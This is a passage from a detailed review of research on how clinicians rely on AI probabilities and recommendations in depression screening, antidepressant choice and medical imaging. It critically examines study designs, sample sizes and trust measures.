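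The participants saw no such errors, because the model's output agreed with the PHQ-8 on all four recordings. At the error rates above, the model would classify two depressed and two non-depressed speakers picked at random all correctly only about one time in four. Participants therefore judged a model that seemed more accurate than it was.

Over-reliance could not appear in this study, because anyone who copied the model would have matched the PHQ-8 every time. Participants said after each recording whether they thought the speaker was depressed and why, so under-reliance could have appeared, but Feng doesn't report how many of those answers agreed with the model or with the PHQ-8. The results cover how participants felt while deciding and what they thought of the system.

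### Decision confidence, workload and trust

Participants who saw the probability without an explanation were the least confident in their decisions. Average confidence was higher, and similar, in the audio-only and explanation groups. Feng suggests that people find a number without reasons less reliable, and that it can distract them when it contradicts their own impression. One participant in the probability group (P9) said she would be more comfortable with "more details to the numbers". Feng's explanation is plausible, because a listener who thinks the speaker is fine and then sees a high probability faces a conflict that audio-only listeners don't, and has no further information to help resolve it.

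However, all three people in the probability group were studying clinical psychology, compared with one of the four in the explanation group. Students who know the diagnostic criteria well may be more aware of how much a recording leaves out, so they might have reported lower confidence with any of the three screens. Random assignment evens out differences like this in a large sample but can't be expected to do so with ten people.

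The procedure also changed partway through. From the seventh participant on, the researchers tested people's understanding of the screen right after the tutorial video. Two of the four people in the explanation group followed the new procedure, as did one of the three people in each of the other groups.

Feng ran no significance tests because the sample was too small, and reports only group averages. In a group of three, one hesitant person can produce a gap like this. I would not be surprised if a larger study found the same dip in confidence, but this study is weak evidence for it.

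The explanation group had the most to look at but reported the lowest workload. They also found their system the hardest to use, while the audio-only group found theirs the easiest. The explanation group was still keener than the probability group to use the system often, and rated the probability as more useful. They found the spectrogram the hardest part to understand.

Feng measured trust in two ways and got opposite results. After each recording, participants rated the statement "I trusted the system", and the probability group gave higher ratings. At the end of the session, they filled in a six-item questionnaire on whether the system was competent and dependable, and the explanation group scored higher, except on consistency. Feng interprets this to mean that people need time to build trust in a complicated system. If so, the explanation group's ratings should have risen from the first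 recording to the fourth, but the published averages can't show whether they did. The two measures may also capture different things, since a rating given right after a recording probably depends on that recording.

Only the final questionnaire therefore supports the abstract's claim that more explanation increases trust. The paper's summary also states that trust was comparable in the explanation and audio-only groups. This makes little sense, because the audio-only group had no AI to trust and did not fill in the trust questionnaire.

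### What participants said they would do with the number

The answers to the open questions at the end of the session are more informative than the ratings. P4, a clinical psychology student in the explanation group, was the strictest. Even with a high probability on the screen, she said, "I would still have to confirm based on content that meets DSM-5 criteria". Whether the screen showed 0.65 or 0.95, she would need to ask the bus driver why he stopped fishing.

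P7, a public health student, said she would rely on the system less than on her own skills and what she had learned, which Feng takes to mean the DSM-5. P9 was more welcoming and would use the system alongside the diagnostic criteria, as a "quantitative supplement" to what the patient told her.

P4 and P9 could disagree about a borderline patient. Suppose the driver denies feeling sad and his daughter isn't sure. P9 could let the 0.65 tip her towards counting depressed mood as present. P4 would have to find the symptom in what the driver or his daughter says, so she could use the number as a reason to ask another question but not as evidence for a criterion. P7's remark fits either approach.

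Feng concludes that participants' main aim was often to feel confident in their own decision, whether or not they used the output, and quotes P4 as an example. P4's words also fit a simpler reading, that she was describing a rule of always checking the criteria. Someone who mainly wants to feel confident can stop once a high probability has made her so, but P4 said she would check the criteria anyway. The study can't separate the two motives because it never let participants stop early or ask for more information.

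Participants also gave reasons for caution. P7 worried that the classifier would misjudge people with an unusual cadence until it had learned how they speak. P5 said many of the recorded speakers seemed to come from California and that people elsewhere sound different. P8 saw a probability of 0.65 while a speaker was talking about something positive, but she still thought parts of the system were fairly accurate.

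But P2 thought the system might detect acoustic details that people can't easily hear. This is the best reason to show clinicians a speech classifier's output, since a model that detected only what they already hear would add little.

Langley (2023), in *Assessing Depression Severity From Speech*, compared clinicians and models on the same recordings. Twelve clinicians listened to one-minute clips of 72 people and estimated how severe each person's depression was. Langley compared their estimates with scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, a standard measure of severity. Agreement was 0.47 for the clinicians and 0.35 for a model that analysed the sound, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians did not see the model's estimates, so the study did not test whether they would rely on them. The results do suggest that it was reasonable for Feng's participants to put their own judgment first.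 A less accurate model could still help if it misjudged different people than the clinicians did, and newer models may be more accurate.

Several of Feng's participants preferred to use the system before diagnosis. P4 thought it could help people without mental health training decide whom to refer, and P5 wanted it for intake sessions. In both cases, a clinician would still assess the patient afterwards.

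### A model for choosing between four treatments

Kelly (2025) interviewed five psychologists for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. They work for Denmark's Internet Psychiatry Clinic, a free public service that offers online cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with mild to moderate depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia, such as a fear of heights. People refer themselves and fill in questionnaires, which the psychologists screen to decide who should have a clinical interview.

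The psychologists tried PrISM, the Probabilistic Integrated Scoring Model, which estimates which of those four treatments suits a patient. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (Kelly, Jensen and colleagues, March 2025) describes how it works. The model uses 91 pieces of information, mostly answers to the PHQ-9 and to questionnaires on anxiety, panic and phobias, plus background facts such as education, alcohol use and earlier diagnoses.

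PrISM first turns each questionnaire into a total, much as a clinician would, except that some answers count for more than others. The model learns these weights from past patients. It then combines the totals with the background facts into one score for each treatment, and converts the four scores into probabilities:

p(treatment) = e^(score for that treatment) / (sum of e^(score) over all four treatments)

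For example, scores of 2 for depression, 1 for social phobia, 0 for panic disorder and −1 for specific phobia become probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

PrISM's four probabilities always add up to 1, with no option for "none of these". A depression probability of 0.64 means that treatment for depression is the most likely of the four to be right, assuming one of them is. If the bus driver turned out to have bipolar disorder, or an ordinary reaction to his mother's death, PrISM would still divide the probability among the same four treatments. Feng's classifier estimates something different, so the same number from it would not mean the same thing.

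The training labels are closer to a clinical diagnosis than a PHQ-8 cut-off is. They record the treatment that the clinic's psychologists chose after reading the questionnaires and conducting a semi-structured interview, with a case conference for unclear cases. PrISM can also learn the clinic's habits from these labels. If the psychologists usually treat depression first in patients who also have social phobia, PrISM will tend to favour depression for them too.

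The abstract of the March paper gives the sample size as 1,088 people, but its methods section and Kelly's interview study both give 1,068. The 1,088 is almost certainly a mistake. The methods section splits the 1,068 into 801 people for training the model and 267 for testing it, and the numbers for the four treatments in the training set add up to 801.

In the test set, PrISM identified 72 of the 89 patients whom the psychologists had assigned to depression treatment. It also classified 23 others as having depression, 13 of whom had been treated for social phobia and 10 for panic disorder. These results show how well PrISM sorts patients but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

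### How the psychologists read the violin plots

PrISM shows its probabilities as violin plots, one for each treatment, on a scale from 0 to 100%. To draw them, the software runs the model 100 times on the same patient and randomly switches off 5% of its connections each time. The results differ slightly from run to run, and a short, fat violin means they were close together. If the violins for depression and panic disorder overlap, both treatments are credible according to the model.

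Kelly interviewed the psychologists, five of the clinic's nine screeners, one at a time for up to an hour each. Each looked through the records of invented patients, said which treatment seemed right, then asked PrISM for its prediction and explored the reasons for it, thinking aloud throughout. They saw no figures on the model's accuracy.

The psychologists often mixed up the technical terms Kelly had given them for the probability and its spread, but they had little trouble with the picture. P4 looked for the "big round shape" and where it sat on the scale. P3 noticed that the estimate for social phobia ran from 20% to 40% and took this to mean that the model was unsure. (Kelly numbers the participants as Feng does, but these are different people.)

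P1 said that a probability of 70% might be enough if there wasn't much uncertainty either. This isn't a threshold, because P1 also said that the level of the probability didn't really matter and that the team should review any patient whose violin plots overlapped too much. Both remarks suggest that P1 wanted one treatment to be clearly ahead of the others. When the probabilities of four treatments add up to 100%, a treatment at 70% is at least 40 points ahead of the next.

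The model's clear top prediction can still be wrong, even when its violin plot is narrow. The plot's width shows only how much the result changes when parts of the model are switched off. It can't reflect what the patient wrote in their own words, because PrISM never receives that text.

### The phobia that most of them missed

One fictional patient, a 37-year-old software developer called Mark, was afraid of bridges and heights. The psychologists had only his questionnaire answers and background details. They normally rely on total scores, but Mark's were all low, and most of the psychologists found the case hard. PrISM predicted specific phobia, mainly because Mark had answered yes to a question about having a phobia.

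P3 opened the explanation and said, "Oh, didn't see that." P2 thought it would have been right to check the fear questionnaire. The violin plot alone led P1 to consider a possibility they had not thought of.

This is the clearest example in either study of a model's output helping someone. PrISM's output sent the psychologists back to an answer already in the record, and they could judge for themselves what it meant. Feng's participants had no similar way to check the output, since most of them could not tell whether a highlighted patch of spectrogram was a sign of depression.

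However, this is only one case, and the researchers wrote it. Kelly doesn't describe a case where PrISM was clearly wrong but gave a convincing reason, so we don't know whether the psychologists would have noticed the error. P2 was undecided about a patient with signs of both depression and social anxiety, and adopted PrISM's prediction. That was reasonable because either treatment could have been justified, but it suggests that psychologists who are unsure may go with the model's prediction.

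### How trust developed, and where it stopped

Kelly describes the interviews as a "trust journey" in four stages. The psychologists first saw a reason to use AI, mainly to save time on routine screening. They then worked out how PrISM reached its predictions, weighed the risks of depending on it, and decided when to do so. By the last stage, disagreeing with the model made them pause but did not destroy their trust. One psychologist, P2, disagreed with part of its reasoning about specific phobia but said this didn't make the model less trustworthy.

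The stages describe these five interviews reasonably well, but the interview guide followed much the same order, from attitudes to AI, through first impressions and explanations, to trust. Kelly acknowledges that this order may have shaped the pattern. Kelly also designed the model and its screen, conducted the interviews and carried out one of the two analyses. People tend to be polite about a system when its designer is interviewing them. Four of the five clinicians already used generative AI privately, which may have made them more open to it than their colleagues.

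Agreement with the model helped build trust. P4 trusted PrISM more after using it because "it agrees with me", but added that both of them might be wrong. That doubt is justified because PrISM was trained on the decisions of this clinic's psychologists, so its agreement with one of them may reflect a habit the psychologists share.

The clinicians trusted the model only for some tasks. P2 said it worked like a screener, not a clinician, and would not trust it to make a diagnosis. P3 was happy for it to send the "clear yeses" straight to an interview. P5 was comfortable with it confirming patients but not rejecting them, since an automatic rejection could cut someone off from treatment.

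Letting everyone through also causes problems, because the clinic can't treat people who are severely ill or at high risk of suicide. PrISM's output shows neither severity nor risk. A worrying answer to the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts is added to the depression total along with the other answers. P4 said that when a screener misses something important, the patient opens up for an hour and is then turned away for a reason already stated in the application.

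All five wanted PrISM to consider free text, the part of the form where patients describe their problems in their own words. P2 said this was where screeners got most of their information. P5 said a patient can look like a clear case of depression on the scores, but the text can show that the clinic should reject the application. A high probability with a narrow violin plot would not prevent the clinic from accepting such a patient by mistake.

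### Why the two groups reacted differently

The Danish psychologists were more comfortable with their model, PrISM, than Feng's students were with theirs. This is probably partly because PrISM uses questionnaires that screeners already work with every day, whereas the students had to learn what a spectrogram was from a tutorial video. The decision was also easier to leave to the model, because a patient whom PrISM sends to an interview will still meet a psychologist, while Feng asked participants outright whether the speaker had depression. When the Danish psychologists considered using PrISM for diagnosis, they became as cautious as P4 in Feng's study.

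The display may also have mattered, since PrISM showed competing possibilities and reasons, while Feng's probability group saw only a number. But the studies differ in too many ways, including the participants' experience and who asked the questions, for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature.

### Is there a larger study?

In the paper on Feng's pilot, the researchers said they were still recruiting and would run statistical tests on a bigger sample. Feng presented the pilot results in November 2024, and two years later there is no sign of a larger follow-up.

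The psychologists in *SimClinician* are simulated. Across 480,000 trials based on 276 interviews, a program decided whether they accepted the model's output, overrode it or deferred the decision. The main result is that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. An increase was built in, because the programmers set the chance of acceptance at 70%, 50% or 20% depending on the estimated risk, and their rule for this added friction turns an unlikely override into an acceptance. The simulation is useful for testing software before a trial, but it can't show what real psychologists would do.

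Studies with real users are rare throughout psychiatry. *Bridging AI innovation and healthcare*, an article on voice-based tests, cites a review of 308 psychiatric prediction models in which only one diagnostic model had been formally assessed for usefulness in practice. The nearest study that let a larger group of clinicians revise their estimates after seeing a model's predictions is about psychosis. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, 24 psychiatrists estimated the chances of remission for 66 patients, and seeing the model's predictions did not make them more accurate overall.

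## How often do clinicians change their decision when the AI disagrees?

Experiments in medicine have found that clinicians change their decision from about one in five to four in five times when an AI disagrees. No experiment in this section showed a model's probability to clinicians who had already diagnosed or ruled out depression and counted how many changed their minds. The closest evidence comes from treatment decisions in mental health and from diagnosis in other branches of medicine.

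### Physicians deciding whether to treat

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (npj Mental Health Research, 2025), Ryan, Yang and colleagues tested 420 US primary care physicians on treatment or referral decisions. The AI gave a recommendation and a score.

Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman. In half the cases she had symptoms of depression, and the physician had to decide whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. In the other half she had symptoms of ADHD, and the physician had to decide whether to refer her for an assessment. Ryan and colleagues call both options "treatment". The physicians first rated how far they agreed that she was a good candidate for treatment. They then read about an invented AI tool called MedAssist, which at random either recommended treatment or didn't. Finally, they answered yes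 or no on whether to treat her.

| First view | AI's advice | Physicians | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against treating | Treat | 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| Against treating | Don't treat | 33 | 6 (18.2%) | 2 (6.1%) |
| For treating | Don't treat | 181 | 39 (21.5%) | 48 (26.5%) |
| For treating | Treat | 176 | 8 (4.5%) | 12 (6.8%) |

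The paper gives percentages and odds ratios but not the counts. The counts in the table match those percentages, add up to 420 and yield the published confidence intervals.

When the AI disagreed, 59 of 211 physicians (28%) changed their decision. Of the 30 who were first against treating, 20 switched (67%), but the group is so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 81%. Of the 181 who were first in favour, 39 switched (22%), with a plausible range of 16% to 28%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

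Among physicians who initially decided against treatment, 66.7% changed their decision when the AI disagreed, compared with 18.2% when it agreed. Ryan and colleagues write that these physicians were nine times more likely to change their decision when the AI disagreed, but nine is the odds ratio (confidence interval 2.8 to 28.9). The ratio of the percentages is 3.7.

The 18.2% needs explaining because these six physicians were against treating, the AI also advised against it, and they then treated. Some of them may have been undecided. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the study plan in *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*. Under that plan, the software counted "neither agree nor disagree" as a negative answer when it assigned the next scenario. If the analysis did the same, the group "against treating" includes physicians with no firm view, who then had to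 choose yes or no.

Some of the 20 who switched would therefore probably have treated the patient anyway. It is fairer to measure the AI's influence by comparing the two kinds of advice. Among physicians first against treating, the share who treated was 48 percentage points higher when the AI advised treatment than when it advised against it. Among those first in favour, the difference was 17 points. Both are large effects for a tool the physicians had only just read about. But the scenarios had no right answer, so we can't tell from these results whether the physicians who switched were relying too much on the AI.

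### What clinicians say about their own changes

The AI advised 30 physicians to treat against their first view. Twenty changed their decision, but only eight said they would have decided differently without the AI, so at least 12 changed their decision without attributing the change to the AI. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these physicians were less aware of the AI's influence or less willing to admit it.

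A less troubling explanation for part of this gap may be that some of the undecided physicians would have treated anyway. If 18% of the 30 would have done so, as in the group that got the opposite advice, the AI accounts for 14 or 15 of the switches. That is still more than eight, but the difference is uncertain with so few people.

The gap was reversed among the 181 physicians who first favoured treatment and were then advised against it by the AI. Forty-eight said the AI had made the difference, but only 39 had changed their decision, so at least nine reported an influence that their answers don't show. A general reluctance to admit being influenced can't explain this.

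An antidepressant pilot also found over-reporting. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 physicians, 13 of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug for three invented patients with depression. The software recorded their choice before and after they saw simulated AI predictions. One display showed only the probabilities of remission and of three side effects for each of five drugs. The other two also ranked the drugs, using weights that either a panel of experts or the physician had chosen.

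| Display | Changed their choice | Said they had changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities alone | 5 of 19 (26.3%) | 12 of 22 (54.5%) |
| Ranking with experts' weights | 3 of 19 (15.8%) | 8 of 22 (36.4%) |
| Ranking with the physician's weights | 6 of 18 (33.3%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |

These counts are also calculated from the published percentages. The first choice was missing in ten of the 66 trials. Even if the physician had changed the choice in all ten, there would be 24 changes, fewer than the 33 that physicians reported, so the missing data can't fully explain the mismatch. Perhaps some physicians answered yes because the display made them reconsider, even though they kept the same drug.

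When a tool shows probabilities without a recommendation, the physician has to work out whether they conflict with their choice. For one patient, the chance of remission ranged from 39% to 46% across the five drugs, while the chance of weight gain ranged from 1.2% to 50%. A physician would have good reason to switch drugs if they were worried about weight gain, but very little if they were interested only in remission.

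Self-reports were too low in one group of Ryan's physicians and too high in the other group and in the pilot. Asking clinicians in a survey whether an AI changed their mind is therefore a poor substitute for recording their opinion before they see the output.

### When the advice is wrong

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, used a similar task with right and wrong answers. They asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommended drug, which was a good choice in eight cases and a bad one in four.

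The recommendation came with the probability that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months and the probability that they would stop taking it. The first was always between 0.70 and 0.80 for the recommended drug, even when that drug was a poor choice, so clinicians couldn't use it to spot bad recommendations.

Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Only the loss from bad advice was statistically significant. Anyone who followed every bad recommendation would have scored 0 on those cases, so the clinicians were far from deferring completely. They received two good recommendations for every bad one, so the gain and the loss cancelled out, and the average with AI was 0.356. The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667.

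A more accurate system would shift that balance. Clinicians who used one system for months might also learn when to ignore it, but Jacobs and colleagues prevented this by telling participants that each recommendation came from a different model.

In their study, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians were with machine learning, the more useful they rated the recommendations. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study published in July 2026, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Their opinion of the AI's reliability made no difference.

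Bad advice did much more harm in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. The task was diagnosis, and the AI suggested a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. On these, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

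Clinicians can also make the same mistake as the AI without relying on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* checked for this by including consultations in which the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see its output. Physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong AI diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and most of the 29 matches might have happened anyway. Without this comparison, an experimenter would count all 29 as over-reliance.

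When an AI disagrees with a clinician's diagnosis, changing it is often the right decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, the AI disagreed with the clinician's initial diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases (79%), and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, only 32% of their final diagnoses were correct. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis less often (66%) than senior residents (84%) or junior residents (80%).

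That AI was right most of the time, so the high rate of acceptance served patients well. Clinicians would have less reason to defer to a depression classifier that wrongly flags many people. They can also err by rejecting correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early esophageal cancer disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

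Experience seems to somewhat protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that compared correct with incorrect advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow it. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI gave wrong advice.

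### Trusting the AI less but agreeing with it more

Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) found in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* that psychiatrists disliked advice they believed came from an AI, which might be expected to make them ignore it. The study showed 83 psychiatrists, more than half of them still in training, the same four treatment recommendations for an invented patient with depression. Half believed an AI had written the recommendations, and half believed a psychiatrist had. Two of the recommendations were deliberately bad, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working.

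The psychiatrists rated correct advice lower when it came from the AI than when it supposedly came from a colleague, but they rated bad advice about the same whatever its source. Maslej and colleagues suggest that a bad recommendation makes people look more closely at the case, so the source matters less. If psychiatrists acted on these ratings, they would under-rely on the AI, discounting it most when it was right. However, the participants only rated the advice and did not choose a treatment.

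The label seems to matter less when clinicians have to decide. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also summarises, physicians received diagnostic advice written by human experts but sometimes labelled as AI advice. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. Maslej and colleagues report that almost a third of the radiologists in that experiment always followed the wrong advice.

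A study of strep throat appears to show the same split between attitude and behaviour. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, gave 121 US clinicians eight cases to diagnose from a description and a photograph of the throat. For the first four, they saw the Centor score, an established checklist that gives a probability of strep. For the other four, an AI labelled each case positive or negative, with one of three kinds of supporting information. The AI's labels were always right, but the clinicians didn't know that.

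Clinicians agreed with the AI in 63% to 76% of cases, depending on which supporting information was displayed, and with the Centor score in 42%. Yet with two of the three displays, they reported trusting the AI less than the Centor score, with averages of 4.65 and 4.62 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score.

The lower trust is believable, but the comparison of agreement is biased against the Centor score. In the positive cases, the score gave a probability of strep of only 11% to 17%. A "negative" answer is consistent with a 15% probability, but Gomez and colleagues counted it as disagreement. A clinician who answered "negative" every time would have agreed with the score in half the cases, more than the actual 42%.

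The AI's label was easier to agree with than a low probability. Researchers would also find it hard to score agreement with the low depression probabilities in Ishikawa and Duke's audit.

The clinicians' distrust showed in how often they recommended confirmatory tests. When a patient had no strep, they recommended one 45% and 51% of the time with the two less trusted AI displays, compared with 30% for the Centor score. So a clinician could accept the AI's answer and still order a test in case it was wrong.

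### How much weight radiologists gave a probability

The best measurement of how clinicians use a model probability comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and set a slider to the probability that each condition was present. For some patients, the screen also showed an AI's probabilities. The task was diagnosis, with no recommendation. The researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

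To measure the weight of the AI's number, they needed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without it. One group of 33 read each of 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers then fitted this equation:

log-odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log-odds without AI

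The likelihood ratio is the multiplier from the calculation for the three clinics, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A radiologist who gave full weight to both the AI and their own reading would have b = 1 and d = 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave about a quarter of full weight to the AI and nearly full weight to their own reading. In another version, b was 0.53, still well below the weight on their own reading.

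Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 30% chance that the bus driver is depressed, and the classifier's output has a likelihood ratio of 4.3. If the output were independent evidence, the psychologist should raise their estimate to 65%. With the radiologists' weights, they would raise it to only 41%. A psychologist who diagnoses depression above 50% would change their mind at 65% but not at 41%.

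However, the output isn't independent evidence if the classifier analysed the interview that the psychologist has just heard. Similarly, when a faint shadow on an X-ray raises both a radiologist's and an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the AI's estimate partly repeats what the radiologist has already counted. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists updated as if the AI's estimate were independent, though they didn't give it much weight.

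Because radiologists gave the AI too little weight and neglected the overlap between its information and their own, it didn't make their diagnoses more accurate on average, even though it was more accurate than 78% of them. It improved accuracy when it gave a probability close to zero and reduced accuracy when its probability was near the middle of the scale. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself reduce accuracy, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The harm comes from neglecting the overlap, which can lead a radiologist to adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

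The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, and only 16% of those who answered the final survey called it inaccurate. Most seem to have thought well of the AI but given it too little weight. They varied a good deal, and 48% did better with the AI than without it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed the radiology data with other models of how people revise their beliefs, and ran a separate experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation in words. People gave the AI too little weight in both. This supports the finding, but a true replication would need new radiologists. The reanalysis also found that when the AI's probability was above 0.66 or below 0.33, radiologists changed their assessments more if it contradicted an extreme opinion of their own.

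The two experiments don't establish that clinicians under-rely on probabilities and over-rely on recommendations, even though the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed many wrong categories. The experiments used different images, systems and ways of measuring reliance, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately inserted errors, and no participant in either experiment saw the same AI output in both forms.

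### Does it matter which way the advice points?

Ryan and colleagues conclude that physicians conform more readily when an AI recommends action. One reason they suggest is that a physician who declines a treatment the AI explicitly recommended may fear liability if the patient gets worse.

A simpler explanation is that the advice to treat was stronger than the advice not to. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same 420 physicians, reports that the AI placed the patient in the 95th percentile for suitability when it recommended treatment and in the 52nd when it didn't. The 52nd percentile is only about average, so a physician who wanted to treat could reasonably think it was no reason to stop. No physician saw a very low score, such as the 5th percentile.

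How many decisions the advice changed also depended on the physicians' initial views. Compared with advice against treating, advice to treat multiplied the odds of treating by 9 among physicians initially against it (confidence interval 2.8 to 28.9) and by about 5.8 among those initially in favour (2.6 to 12.8). These intervals overlap so much that the true effects could be equal. But an equal effect on the odds can change the probability of treating by very different amounts. For example, multiplying the odds by six raises a 20% chance of treating to 60%, but an 80% chance only to 96%. Most physicians initially in favour were already very likely to treat, so the same advice changed fewer of their decisions.

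Liability fits the data less well. Ryan and colleagues also use it to explain why so few of the physicians who switched to treating acknowledged the AI's influence, suggesting they were trying to "cover their tracks". But the study's plan promised anonymous answers, and physicians who got the opposite advice reported more influence than their decisions showed. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists raise their estimates when the AI's probability is higher but don't lower them when it is lower, because ruling out a disease is legally risky. They rejected this explanation because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI gave a probability near zero.

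Participants in both studies faced little legal pressure, though, because one study used an invented patient and the other used old cases. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists' deference to an AI depended on whether they believed its output would go into the patient's file. Liability could therefore matter more in a clinic than in these experiments.

The cost of missing a case could also produce a difference without any thought of lawsuits. A clinician should treat when

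p / (1 − p) > cost of treating someone who doesn't need it / cost of missing someone who does

where p is the probability that the patient needs treatment. If missing a patient is four times as bad as treating one needlessly, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the clinician should treat whenever p is above 20%. Someone who starts at 70% can then take a lot of discouragement from an AI before reaching the point where they should stop.

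Some of the evidence fits this. In Ryan's study, 357 of the 420 physicians (85%) favoured treatment before they saw the AI's output, as we would expect if their threshold for treating was low. The strep throat clinicians ordered many tests for patients whom the AI had labelled negative, and a test is an easy way to avoid missing an infection. One of Kelly's Danish psychologists was happy to let a model confirm patients but not reject them.

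But if the harm from a mistake were the main reason, the type of decision should matter too, because a needless ADHD referral usually does less harm than a needless antidepressant. Ryan and colleagues found no difference between the two types of decision, but they could easily have missed one because the group that switched most had only 30 people, split between the two scenarios. Kim and colleagues report that the physicians deciding about an antidepressant said they relied more on their own examination, but only by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

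An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the direction and strength of the advice independently, and by telling some physicians that the AI's output will go on the patient's record. Until someone runs it, the gap between 67% and 22% is weak evidence that clinicians follow advice to act more readily than advice not to act.

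## Why can an output look wrong, and how do clinicians respond?

In Feng's speech study, participant P8 was listening to someone talk about something positive when she noticed that the screen showed a probability of depression of "like 0.65", which she pointed out was above 0.5. Feng gives this as an example of a counterintuitive output, one that conflicts with what the listener hears.

Such a conflict isn't necessarily an error. Feng doesn't report which recording P8 had in mind, so the cause is unknown, but the way the system works suggests several possibilities, most of which a clinician could check in a few minutes.

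### Where the 0.65 could have come from

When an output looks wrong, the easiest thing to check is which probability the clinician meant. P8's "at that point" suggests she meant the probability for the passage that was playing rather than the average for the whole interview. If four passages get 0.65, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, the interview gets 0.40. A listener who took 0.65 as the overall result would think the classifier had rated depression more likely than not, when the average is below 0.5.

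The model's output agreed with the PHQ-8 on all four recordings. If P8 was listening to one of the two speakers who scored below 10, the 0.65 can't have been the figure for the interview, assuming a threshold of 0.5. If she was listening to one of the other two, the high number matched what the speaker had reported on the questionnaire, even if the story was happy.

The number also doesn't follow the conversation moment by moment, because it changes only when a new block of 21 utterances begins. A story about a holiday might take up five of those utterances, and bad sleep the rest. Since participants heard finished recordings, the number may also have covered utterances that hadn't played yet. On the plot of each utterance's contribution, P8 could click on a point to hear that utterance. If the highest points lay outside the happy story, the story and the number would not conflict.

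If the cheerful remarks fall within the passage the model flagged, the most likely reason is that the model analyses only the sound of speech. Feng notes that depressed people often speak more slowly and with less variation in pitch, and someone can describe a lovely weekend in that voice. The clinician can replay the passage and listen for pace and pitch. Slowing that other people can see is a DSM-5 symptom of depression, so slow speech would be worth following up anyway.

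A pleasant topic is also weaker evidence against depression than it seems, because the DSM-5 criteria cover two weeks and one cheerful story reveals little about mood over that period. Moon and colleagues asked 3,699 people in South Korea to describe a happy memory and a painful one. A model trained only on the text of the happy memories identified people with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more about as well as one trained on the painful memories, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.73. GPT-4.1, without such training, reached 0.58 on the happy memories and 0.69 on the painful ones. The wording of happy stories does seem to contain signs of depression, but not obvious ones.

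The speaker may also be unlike the people in the training data, which worried the participants who mentioned regional speech and unusual cadence. Feng's classifier gets a single recording, so it can't distinguish a voice that has gone flat from one that was always flat. DSM-5 counts only changes from how the person was before, and a relative can often identify them. The bus driver's daughter, for example, would know whether he has always talked like this.

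An output can also look wrong because the model is wrong. A model with the error rates of Feng's classifier could be wrong about more than half the people it flags. The clinician can check by giving the patient the PHQ-8, because the model was trained to predict that score. A low score would mean the prediction was probably wrong, though it wouldn't rule out depression.

Finally, the model may have detected something the listener missed. The probability can't confirm this, and the explanation on the screen was little help to P8, who said she would need "so much knowledge" to understand the spectrogram. A clinician can ask about symptoms the interview hasn't covered yet. If those questions reveal nothing, the clinician still can't tell whether the model detected a subtle sign of depression or made an error.

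### Sixteen errors that two psychiatrists reviewed

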